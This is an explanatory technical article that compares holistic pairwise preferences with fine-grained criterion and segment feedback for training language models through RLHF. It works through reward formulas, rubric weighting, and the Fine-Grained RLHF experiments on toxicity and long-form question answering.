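# Fine-grained criterion feedback versus holistic preference labels as a learning signal

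## What a preference label and a criterion label each tell a learner

Large language models first learn to predict text. This alone does not make them follow instructions or avoid false claims, so developers train them further on judgments of their output. Most often, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A rater can also give fine-grained feedback by judging an answer on specific criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, or by marking the sentence where it goes wrong. The added detail should help a model learn, but it costs more to collect and leaves out some information that an overall preference contains.

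### From judgment to trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to use judgments to change a model. Zhao (2026) describes the usual steps in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. The model writes two or more answers to each of a set of prompts, which are questions and instructions that a user might type, and raters judge the answers. The developers then fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number that should be higher for answers the raters liked. Finally, they train the original model, now called the policy. The reward model scores the policy's answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model does the scoring because raters could never read everything the policy writes during training.

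Developers do not let the policy chase the score freely. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, because a reward model is only reliable on text somewhat like the text it learned from. Zhao derives the policy that does best under this penalty:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drifting from that model. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, training multiplies the odds of A against B by $\exp((r_A - r_B)/\beta)$, so only the difference between their rewards matters. If the reward model added ten points to every answer to that prompt, the ideal policy would stay the same.

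Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. Training on a rubric (a list of criteria, usually weighted) replaces the fitted reward model with a grader, which is a language model that judges whether an answer meets a criterion, and a formula that adds up the verdicts. In each case, the information comes from the judgments.

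### Whole answers, single qualities, single passages

A holistic label is a single judgment of a whole output. It can be an overall score, such as 7 out of 10, or a pairwise preference, which records only which of two outputs to the same prompt is better. A criterion label is a judgment of one named quality, such as factual correctness. Many criterion labels are yes or no. A criterion that raters score on a numerical scale, such as verbosity from 0 to 4, is called an attribute. A segment label applies to one part of an output, such as a sentence, a step in a mathematical proof, or sometimes a single token (a word or part of one). A label can be both a criterion label and a segment label, as in "this sentence is factually wrong."

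The choice between holistic and criterion labels is older than language models. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, rubrics come from educational assessment. Examiners turned to analytic scoring, which marks each quality separately, because a single overall mark is vulnerable to the halo effect, in which one striking strength influences how the rater judges everything else.

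*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about AI agents that handle sensitive information, has both kinds of label for the same responses. Each annotator read two responses to a prompt and recorded which was better. The annotator also marked, yes or no, whether each response leaked something sensitive and whether it omitted something the task needed, and described any leak or omission in words. From the preference alone, a learner could not tell whether a response lost because of a leak or an omission.

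### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference is a choice and a reward is a number. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two by turning the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one answer:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To fit the reward model, developers adjust it to make the choices that raters really made as probable as possible. For a pair in which $y^+$ won and $y^-$ lost, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

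$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 when the winner's score is ahead by 1, 0.69 when the two scores are level, and 1.31 when the loser's score is ahead by 1. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount, and these changes are larger the more the model favoured the loser. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with confidence produces almost no update.

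The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so a reward model's raw score has no absolute meaning. Zhao makes this point, as does *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). Two terrible answers produce a preference just as two excellent ones do. By contrast, a criterion label such as "the facts are wrong" applies to an answer regardless of what it is compared with.

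A single preference label also doesn't show how strong the preference was, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the weaknesses of comparisons. Strength can be estimated only from repeated comparisons. If three raters in four prefer A, the estimated score gap is about 1.1, but it is the same whether all raters find A slightly better or most find it much better and some find it worse. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that votes may also split because a real difference is hard to notice. Its analysis of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors choose between two models' answers, found a cyclic pattern (A tends to beat B, B to beat C, and C to beat A) that is larger than chance would produce and that no single score per answer can reproduce.

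Pukdee and colleagues proved that when the data do not obey the formula, a reward model learns the scores whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, on average over the pairs in the data. This is reassuring about the pairs people compared but guarantees nothing about other pairs.

### One comparison worked through

Suppose that a rater compares two answers to a question. Answer A is correct, incomplete and polite. Answer B is wrong, complete and polite. The rater prefers A. Suppose also that a developer has a rubric with weights of 3 for correctness, 2 for completeness and 1 for politeness, and scores each answer by the share of the total weight that it earns. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write this rule as

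$$R(y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j(y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $z_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | yes | no |
| Complete | 2 | no | yes |
| Polite | 1 | yes | yes |
| Score | | 4/6 | 3/6 |

The rubric ranks A first, as the rater did. A's score minus B's is the weight of correctness minus the weight of completeness, all divided by 6. Politeness cancels because both answers have it. The rater's preference therefore shows only that correctness outweighs completeness for this rater. Weights of 30, 2 and 0 or of 3, 2 and 500 would fit that preference equally well.

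*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives the general version. If a reward is a weighted sum of known features, each preference rules out the possible weights on one side of a plane. If each new pair splits the remaining region roughly in half, the number of questions needed grows only a little faster than the number of features. How much a preference reveals depends heavily on the pair. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method using only pairs that differ in at most two features, on the guess that a labeler can reason about those more easily. A and B are such a pair. If A had also been rude, a preference for A would have meant that correctness outweighs completeness and politeness together, a stronger conclusion. But a preference for B would have meant only that the two together outweigh correctness, not which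 one mattered.

This assumes that the learner knows which criteria each answer meets. It usually does in robotics, where the method developed. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers write the features by hand and use comparisons only to set the weights. A reward model for text gets only two passages and a label for the preferred one. If that passage is also shorter, opens with the conclusion or uses fewer bullet points, any of these differences could explain the choice. In Zhao's medical example, the rater chose a cautious answer over a shorter one that omitted an important caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or disliked length, or how the same rater would choose between two longer answers. The learner can separate these explanations only with many comparisons in which the qualities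 vary separately.

### Why the conversion runs one way

Given criterion labels for two answers and a weight for each criterion, a learner can compute a preference by comparing the answers' weighted scores. Xie and colleagues state that the same rubric must apply to both answers, and that a preference does not identify which criteria an answer met. For example, three yes-or-no criteria on two answers allow 64 combinations of labels. If a learner knows the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and assumes the rater follows them without error, "A is better" still leaves 27 possible combinations, while the six criterion labels identify exactly one.

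A preference computed from a rubric reflects only the criteria in that rubric. If the rater also cares about tone or originality and the rubric omits them, the rater's real choice may differ from the computed one, however carefully the checklist is filled in. A holistic label may reflect everything the rater noticed.

Mistakes in single criterion labels do limited harm. Xie and colleagues checked by hand 600 criterion labels assigned by the language model GPT-4o and agreed with 90.9% of them by weight. Agreement was 96.0% on 50 preferences between pairs of answers. The check was small and done by members of the research team, and the benchmark deliberately mixes excellent answers with poor ones, which probably made many of the preferences easy to judge.

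The more serious gap in criterion labels is that they don't show how much each criterion matters. They record that A is correct and incomplete, but not whether correctness matters more than completeness. If the three criteria have equal weights, A and B tie at two out of three each, so the learner cannot rank the answers from six judgments, though a single preference label would rank them. The weights therefore have to come from another source. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, list the options in use: rubric designers can assign the weights, or developers can learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations among criteria, or adapt them during training.

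Experts are not an especially reliable source of criterion weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in expert-written rubrics with the views of a panel of five on which criteria were necessary. On average, the weights agreed weakly with the panel's views. But 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison tended to give more weight to the criterion in a pair that the panel considered less necessary.

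Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested how much the weights in a rubric matter. In their example, a question about the capital of France, equal weights let a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing outscore the right answer without them. They compared weighting methods on six benchmarks of human-style preferences, keeping the criteria and the grader's verdicts the same. Their own method asks a language model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, repeats this for every pair, and computes the weights that best fit the replies. Compared with equal weights, this raised the share of preferences that the rubric predicted correctly from 77.1% to 79.5% on RubricBench and from 72.0% to 76.2% on Precise-IF, a test of exact instruction-following. Asking a model for all the weights at once worked less well, and on two of the six benchmarks it did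 worse than equal weights.

The gains are modest, and the researchers tuned two settings of their method separately for each benchmark, which makes it look slightly better than it is. The gains carried over when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the rubric scores. They measured how often a judge preferred its answers to a reference model's, correcting for length. The rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the method's weights. The same grader judged each criterion in both runs, and the extra improvement came from knowing how much each criterion mattered.

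### Sample efficiency and controllability

"Sample efficiency" can mean how much a model learns per label, per minute of annotation or per training step, and a method that is more efficient by one measure can be less efficient by another.

Efficiency per label depends on how one counts the labels. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B and gives either one preference label or six criterion labels. Criterion feedback has a large advantage if the six labels count as one annotated pair, but if they count separately, they must together be six times as useful as the preference label to match its efficiency. Labels also differ in how much they help a learner. Pukdee and colleagues show that the number of comparisons a reward model needs depends on the margin between the answers in each pair and on how well the comparisons link the answers to one another. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* makes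 a related argument that the amount of attended information in each label matters, and that the number of labels is a poor guide to it.

Developers pay for annotation time, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that labelers take about three times as long to write feedback in words as to state a preference. A written comment therefore has to teach a learner more than three times as much as a preference to be worth the extra time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes a similar tradeoff for rankings of several answers, which carry more information than a yes or no but burden the labeler more. The time needed for yes-or-no criteria is harder to estimate, because a rater can tell at a glance whether an answer is polite, while checking its facts can take several minutes. But a rater who gives an honest preference should have checked the facts already, in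 which case recording the result takes only a few more seconds. Yes-or-no criteria may also make up for some of the extra time by producing more consistent labels. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, cites agreement of about 89% for yes-or-no checklists, and observes that choosing between two candidates of similar quality forces raters to break ties subjectively.

A single reward for a long answer doesn't directly show the policy which sentence earned it, while rewards after each sentence narrow down the possibilities. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) cites evidence that token-level feedback can make RLHF significantly more effective. Even if finer feedback reduces the number of policy updates, it may not reduce total computing, because a grader that checks criteria one at a time has to run once for each. Xie and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter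 grader that wrote out its verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time as their 1.7-billion-parameter one, and the policy trained with it ended up slightly worse.

Controllability is how far a developer can move one chosen behaviour of the policy by changing the labels, weights or criteria. In the worked example, raising the weight of completeness from 2 to 4 gives A a score of 4/8 and B a score of 5/8, which reverses the ranking without any new judgments. A developer with only preferences would have to collect new ones from raters with new instructions, and the reward model might still not learn the intended change. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* describes this control as a main attraction of rubrics. Confirming it requires checking whether the trained policy writes more complete answers, and whether anything else about its answers changes.

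### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An experiment testing whether criterion labels teach better than preference labels should change the label and as little else as possible. Both groups of raters should see the same prompts and outputs. If the criterion group judged answers from a stronger model, a better result could come from the answers rather than the labels. *PrivacyAlign* avoids this problem by collecting both kinds of label on the same responses.

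Selecting pairs needs the same care, because some are much more informative than others. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which compares rankings with pairwise preferences using a vision-language model as the judge, sampled queries uniformly at random for all four methods so that none could benefit from choosing better examples. However, one pairwise method called the judge twice per pair and another called it once, so comparing the methods per pair could give a different result from comparing them per call.

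If one kind of label takes longer than the other, an experimenter can't give both groups the same number of labels and the same number of minutes. Equal time or money is the better comparison for a developer deciding which kind to buy. Comparing equal numbers of labels addresses the narrower question of how much information each label holds.

The training method is the hardest thing to hold fixed, because the two labels are usually used in different methods. Preferences train a Bradley-Terry reward model, while criterion labels often go to a grader and a formula. An experimenter could convert the criterion labels into preferences and train the same reward model on both, but the conversion discards the detail whose value is being tested. Most experiments change the label and part of the method together, so they should at least match the policy size, number of training steps and tuning effort.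 Yang and colleagues could change only one thing because they compared two sets of weights on identical criterion verdicts.

A comparison of the two signals also depends on how the resulting policies are evaluated. Xie and colleagues raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643 by training it on rubric scores. This shows that the training worked, but not whether people would prefer that policy's answers to those of a policy trained on preferences. Evaluating both policies by preferences would bias the comparison the other way. A measure that supplied neither set of training labels, such as an independent count of factual errors, has no built-in bias toward either policy.

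## Marked errors against pairwise preferences in long answers

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of labels, and several later experiments build on that comparison. For one set, raters gave ordinary preferences between answers. For the other, they read a single answer, marked each stretch of text that was wrong, and recorded the kind of error. The same raters produced both sets, on answers from the same model. The policies were GPT-2 large and T5-large, which are tiny and weak by 2026 standards, so the differences between the training methods matter more here than the quality any of them reached.

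In their method, Fine-Grained RLHF, the researchers gave rewards more often and used separate reward models to score different kinds of error. They tested more frequent rewards alone on making text less toxic, and both changes together on long answers to factual questions.

### A reward for each error, where it occurs

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model reads the finished answer and the policy gets one number, at the last token. Wu and colleagues instead defined a reward for every token $t$:

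$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, R_{\phi_k}(x, y, j) \;-\; \beta\,\big(\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

The outer sum runs over $K$ reward models, one for each kind of error. Reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, which might be sentences for one model and the whole answer for another. $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token in segment $j$. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one at that position and zero everywhere else, so the policy receives the segment's score, $R_{\phi_k}(x,y,j)$, when the segment ends. The weight $w_k$ sets how much the $k$th kind of error counts.

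The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, applied here token by token. It compares how likely the current policy $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are to write token $a_t$ after the text so far, $s_t$. With one reward model and one segment, the formula reduces to ordinary RLHF.

The paper illustrates the two kinds of feedback with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The sample answer begins with the false claim that water takes longer to boil there, followed by the true claim that it boils at a lower temperature. The reward weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual correctness and 0.3 for completeness. After the first sentence, the policy receives 0.3 for relevance and loses 0.5 for the false claim, for a total of −0.2. After the second, it receives 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1. A preference reward model instead gives the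 whole answer a single reward of −0.35.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), turns these rewards into credit or blame for each token. A second network, the value model, predicts the reward still to come, and PPO credits each token with the later gaps between actual and predicted reward. More distant gaps count for less, at a rate that depends on a setting, $\lambda$. With no other discounting, a gap 40 tokens later keeps about 67% of its size at $\lambda = 0.99$ and about 13% at $\lambda = 0.95$.

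Wu and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each method. On both tasks, the holistic reward worked best with a discount factor of 0.99 and the fine-grained reward with 0.95. This makes sense because a single reward at the end must be propagated back to the opening words, and everything in between also receives credit or blame, while a reward after each sentence only has to be propagated back through that sentence. Whether rating an episode in parts should speed up learning in general is a theoretical question.

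### The same toxicity score, delivered sooner

The toxicity experiment used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts from the web that tend to make GPT-2 produce offensive text. GPT-2 large continued each prompt for at most 48 tokens. The reward came from Perspective, a public classifier that was trained on millions of human annotations and scores text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), with no new human labelling.

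The holistic reward was one minus the Perspective score of the finished text. For the sentence-level reward, the researchers queried Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the change:

$$R(x,y,j) = \text{Tox}(y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}) - \text{Tox}(y_1, \dots, y_j)$$

Suppose that a three-sentence text has a running score of 0.1, then 0.6, then 0.5, and that an empty text scores 0. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, so the second sentence gets the largest penalty. These rewards add up to −0.5, while the holistic reward for the same text is 0.5. The sum and the holistic reward always differ by the same constant, because the intermediate scores cancel, and adding a constant does not change which texts the policy should prefer. Both policies therefore had the same goal, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the reward's timing.

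| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four sampled continuations, averaged over the test prompts and three training runs. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under a larger model, GPT-2 XL, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Compared with the starting model, the sentence-level reward cut toxicity by 58% and the holistic reward by 32%. GeDi and DExperts, which steer GPT-2's word choices without retraining it, reached toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136, but their perplexities were above 22. Diversity of wording barely changed under either reward.

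The two policies differed in more than the timing of their rewards. After separate tuning, the holistic policy trained with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.3$ and the sentence-level policy with 0.1. Wu and colleagues report that a stronger penalty lowers perplexity and raises toxicity, so some of the toxicity gap could come from the weaker penalty. But a weaker penalty should also have made the sentence-level policy less fluent, and it ended up the more fluent of the two. The most likely explanation is that frequent rewards let the policy work with a weaker penalty, which is an advantage of the method.

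Perspective also supplied both the reward and the final measurement. This setup can test how fast a policy learns a given target, but it doesn't show that human readers would find the texts less toxic by the same margin.

In the training curves, toxicity fell much faster per training step under the sentence-level reward. The gain in sample efficiency is smaller when measured per query to Perspective, because a three-sentence text requires three queries instead of one.

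### Six minutes of marking or six minutes of comparing

The second experiment introduced human labels. Wu and colleagues started from ASQA, a data set of ambiguous factual questions. For example, the question of when the French joined the American Revolution on the colonists' side has several defensible answers. The researchers gave the policy each question with relevant Wikipedia passages and had it write a full answer from them. Human-written answers average about 65 words.

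The researchers first trained T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers to get a starting policy, then used it to answer the remaining training questions. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged these answers, producing about 2,800 annotated training examples. The data set is called QA-Feedback. About 70 people took a qualification test, and the researchers kept 15 whose marking they judged to be high quality.

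For the fine-grained labels, a worker read one answer to each question and marked errors of three types:

- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, judged for each sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons);
- facts that contradict the passages or don't appear in them, judged for each sentence;
- missing information, judged for the whole answer.

The worker also pointed to the passage sentences that held any missing information and rewrote the answer to fix everything marked. For the preference labels, the worker read four answers to the question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. In both tasks the worker could see a human-written answer for reference.

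Each task took about six minutes per question, and the researchers paid about $1.65 for either. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes. The equal times are probably the paper's most practical finding, since extra cost is the standard objection to detailed labels. But they are equal per question, and the tasks produced quite different data in that time, either a marked and corrected version of one answer or up to six preferences over four answers. Reading several long texts closely enough to rank them is slow, which favors the fine-grained labels here. The times need not be equal for other material, such as images.

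Two workers annotated the same 300 answers. They rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed on relevance for 83% of sub-sentences, on factual accuracy for 92% of sentences, and on completeness for 85% of answers. These rates are not corrected for chance. Workers called 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time. The paper reports lower agreement on preferences but gives no figure.

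### How well the reward models learned

Each type of error has its own reward model, built on Longformer, an older text encoder that accepts long inputs. The relevance and factuality models are classifiers that return +1 for a segment without an error and −1 for a segment with one. The completeness model scores the whole answer. Wu and colleagues trained it on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, and trained the preference reward model the same way on the workers' choices.

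| Reward model | Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 15,438 sub-sentences, 7,379 with an error | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 5,011 sentences, 1,600 with an error | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 6,821 pairs | 70.9% |
| Overall preference | 14,981 pairs | 57.2% |

The preference model was trained on more than twice as many pairs as the completeness model but was much less accurate, at 57.2%, where chance is 50%. The researchers think this supports their intuition that overall judgments of long text are more ambiguous and subjective than judgments of one kind of error.

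That may be right, but the two accuracies come from different tests. The researchers built the completeness model's pairs automatically, without asking workers to compare answers. They matched each piece of a worker's corrected answer to a sentence in the passages, did the same for four new answers from the policy, and ranked these four by how well their passage sentences overlapped with those of the corrected answer. Because a fixed rule generated the pairs, the completeness model had a consistent pattern to learn, while the preference model had to predict noisy human choices. Some of the 13.7-point gap therefore comes from this difference in labels.

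About 68% of the training sentences contain no factual error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would score about 68% on similar data. The trained factuality model scores roughly ten points higher.

Newer models still find it hard to judge long answers as a whole. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on a set of preferences between long texts in question answering, chat, writing and reasoning, and concluded that current models still lack the ability to judge long outputs.

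### What the trained answers gained

Wu and colleagues trained one policy against the three reward models and another against the preference model. They trained a third on all the human-written answers, with no reward model. The error rates below come from the trained reward models, applied to 948 test questions. Rouge measures word overlap with a human-written answer.

| Policy | Sub-sentences with a relevance error | Sentences with a factual error | Completeness score | Rouge |
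|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 48.7% | 25.1% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| All human-written answers | 49.2% | 24.4% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 51.8% | 21.9% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 48.7% | 18.4% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Both kinds of RLHF reduced factual errors, and the fine-grained kind reduced them about twice as much. Relevance did not change under fine-grained RLHF and got worse under preference RLHF. Workers who marked errors in the outputs for 200 of the test questions found the same ordering.

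In one of the paper's examples, the policies were asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. The starting policy named Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen but gave Meighen one unbroken term to 1926. The fine-grained policy only corrected the dates, while the preference policy also added the years in which Meighen led the Conservative Party.

The workers also judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete than the preference policy's on 39 questions (19.5%), less complete on 19 (9.5%), and equally complete on the rest. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 1% of the time. Against the policy trained on all the human-written answers, the split was 44 to 34, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 31% of the time.

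All of these gains are on the qualities that the fine-grained labels cover. The reward models that supplied the automatic scores also trained the winning policy. The human evaluation is only slightly more independent, since the workers who produced the training labels carried it out under the same instructions. Rouge is not biased toward either kind of training label, and the two policies' Rouge scores are nearly equal, at 49.93 and 49.84.

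The fairest test of the preference policy is which answer people prefer overall, because that is what it was trained on. Workers rated the fine-grained answer better on 30.5% of the 200 questions (61), worse on 24.5% (49), and tied on 45%. A sign test, which leaves out the ties, gives a p-value of about 0.29, so the result is compatible with no difference. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken around 650 untied comparisons, more than the entire test set could have provided at that rate of ties.

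The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. For the same annotation time, marked errors produced answers with fewer of those errors and no visible loss in overall preference. The preference policy was also a weak baseline, because it learned from a reward model that was barely better than chance. A stronger preference model might have matched the marked-error policy on factual errors or beaten it on overall quality. The use of T5-large also limits the experiment. Even in 2023, ChatGPT, given only the instructions and one example, wrote answers that Wu and colleagues found mostly concise and factual, though they lacked the background that this task asks for.

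### Changing the weights

Wu and colleagues tested how far the weights $w_k$ control the policy by training three policies with different relevance weights, keeping the weights for factuality (0.5) and completeness (0.3) fixed. The relevance and factuality columns below show the share of segments without a predicted error.

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
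|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

In practice, the relevance weight controls how much of the passages the policy copies. Halving it made answers 46% longer. On the question about the French, all three policies opened with the same sentences, copied almost word for word from a passage. The policy with the highest relevance weight stopped after the alliance of 1778, the middle one added Britain's declaration of war, and the one with the lowest weight added the names of the treaties behind it.

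Such a small change matters because of how the formula combines the rewards. Suppose the policy correctly copies a sentence with one comma from a passage, and the relevance model marks both halves as off topic. The factuality model adds 0.5 for the sentence, and the relevance model subtracts its weight once for each half. The net reward is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3, and +0.1 at 0.2. Rewards are summed over the answer, not averaged, so every extra sentence with a positive net reward raises the total, and at 0.2 that includes padding like this.

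Adjusting the relevance weight gives strong but rather imprecise control. Changing it also affected length, completeness and the rate of factual errors, and the most relevant answers were the least accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalizes background material, which pushes the policy to answer directly instead of quoting, and that the policy makes things up when it answers directly. When they read 30 random examples by hand, 24 followed the pattern in the table. Each new setting also requires a new training run, which took about 15 hours on two GPUs.

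The rewards also conflict within a single run. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose. Factuality climbed throughout. After that the three settled into a balance. The researchers compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall, which usually trade off because a shorter answer includes less irrelevant material but omits more.

The reward models were removed one at a time to measure what each contributed. The resulting scores come from the development set, the 500 questions used for tuning.

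| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Rouge | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

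Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages and wrote answers close to the output length limit of 200. Its completeness score rose sharply, but three quarters of what it wrote was irrelevant or repetitive. Without the factuality reward, the policy wrote short answers and made more factual errors than it had before any reinforcement learning. Asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it gave $2 billion, which in the passage is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

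Dropping the completeness reward did the least damage. Answers became slightly shorter and left out some background, but the policy still scored higher on completeness than the starting policy. The relevance and factuality rewards produce most of the improvement here, and each needs the other. A developer who writes two sensible criteria but omits the one that constrains them can end up with a worse policy than they started with.

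Wu and colleagues acknowledge that building reward models a developer can weight separately takes real manual effort, because each new task needs its own error types and segment sizes. They also screened their workers carefully, and they leave open how well the method would cope with the careless feedback that users of a deployed product give.

### Successors, and larger models

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used QA-Feedback to test whether more accurate reward models produce better policies. They trained many versions of the relevance, factuality and completeness reward models. Accuracy ranged from around chance to about 70% for relevance and completeness, and from 64% to 77% for factuality. They then trained T5 policies of three sizes against these models, and the moderately accurate ones produced the best policies. They suggest that the most accurate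 reward models overfit and that moderately accurate ones give feedback better suited to the task.

If that holds, the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% is weaker evidence about the resulting policies than it seems. However, the evaluation relied on three more reward models of the same kind, which are themselves wrong on 20% to 30% of judgments. Picking the best policy from a large grid also favours the middle of the range, because more of the candidates are there. Chen and colleagues left models the size of Llama 2 to future work.

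*Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) reuse the data set and its three reward models to test ways of trading one quality against another. Both merge the parameters of several trained policies, which avoids a new training run for each set of weights. *Merge and Guide* also steers the model while it writes. Both papers assume that separate criteria are useful and don't compare them with preferences.

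On larger models, the evidence for a detailed factuality signal is good. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built an evaluator that writes critiques of factual claims and used it to improve two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They report gains of 16.86% and 14.45% on FActScore, which breaks a long text into individual facts and counts how many are supported. Those gains beat the best earlier methods of training for factuality by 8.83% and 6.96%. The comparison was with other factuality methods, so the result supports detailed feedback on one criterion but doesn't show that it beats preferences from the same raters.

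*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) comes closest to repeating that experiment. Its researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter reward model with the help of human critiques written in ordinary language, and another only on the outcome of each comparison. They used each to train a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps. Four language models then judged the two policies' answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The policy trained with the critique-based reward model won 52.3% of comparisons on average, 12.9% ahead of the other. Its answers were also shorter, so the judges weren't simply rewarding length.

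That margin is more convincing than 61 to 49, and it came on a measure of overall preference, where labels of overall preference ought to have the advantage. But a written critique is a different kind of label from a marked sentence, and none of these later studies had the same raters spend the same six minutes on either kind of label, which is what made the 2023 experiment useful to someone with an annotation budget.

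## What theory predicts when an episode is rated in parts

In the toxicity experiment, a policy learned faster from a score after each sentence than from one score for the whole text. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically when dividing a task into parts should speed up learning. Rating more parts can help enormously if each part gets a yes or no, but it barely helps if each part gets a number.

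### Episodes, parts and regret

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a car journey, and has $H$ steps. At each step the learner observes the current state (for a car, its position and surroundings) and takes an action, which leads to a new state. Every pair of state and action has a fixed reward between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, which the learner has to infer from labels.

In classic reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward after every step. Earlier theorists also studied the other extreme, one label per episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020), the learner sees the sum of the episode's rewards. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021), it sees only a random yes or no, with yes more likely after a better episode.

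Du and colleagues study feedback that falls between rating every action and rating the whole episode. They cut each episode into $m$ equal parts and give the learner one segment label at the end of each. In their driving example, an annotator can judge how the car crossed an intersection or parked more easily than they can judge a single turn of the wheel or the whole trip.

The labels come in two forms. A numerical label is the sum of the rewards in the part, plus a random error for each step. A yes/no label is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with

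$$P(\text{thumbs-up}) = \sigma(\text{sum of the rewards in the part})$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, that the Bradley-Terry model uses. A Bradley-Terry label compares two outputs, though, while this one judges a single part on its own.

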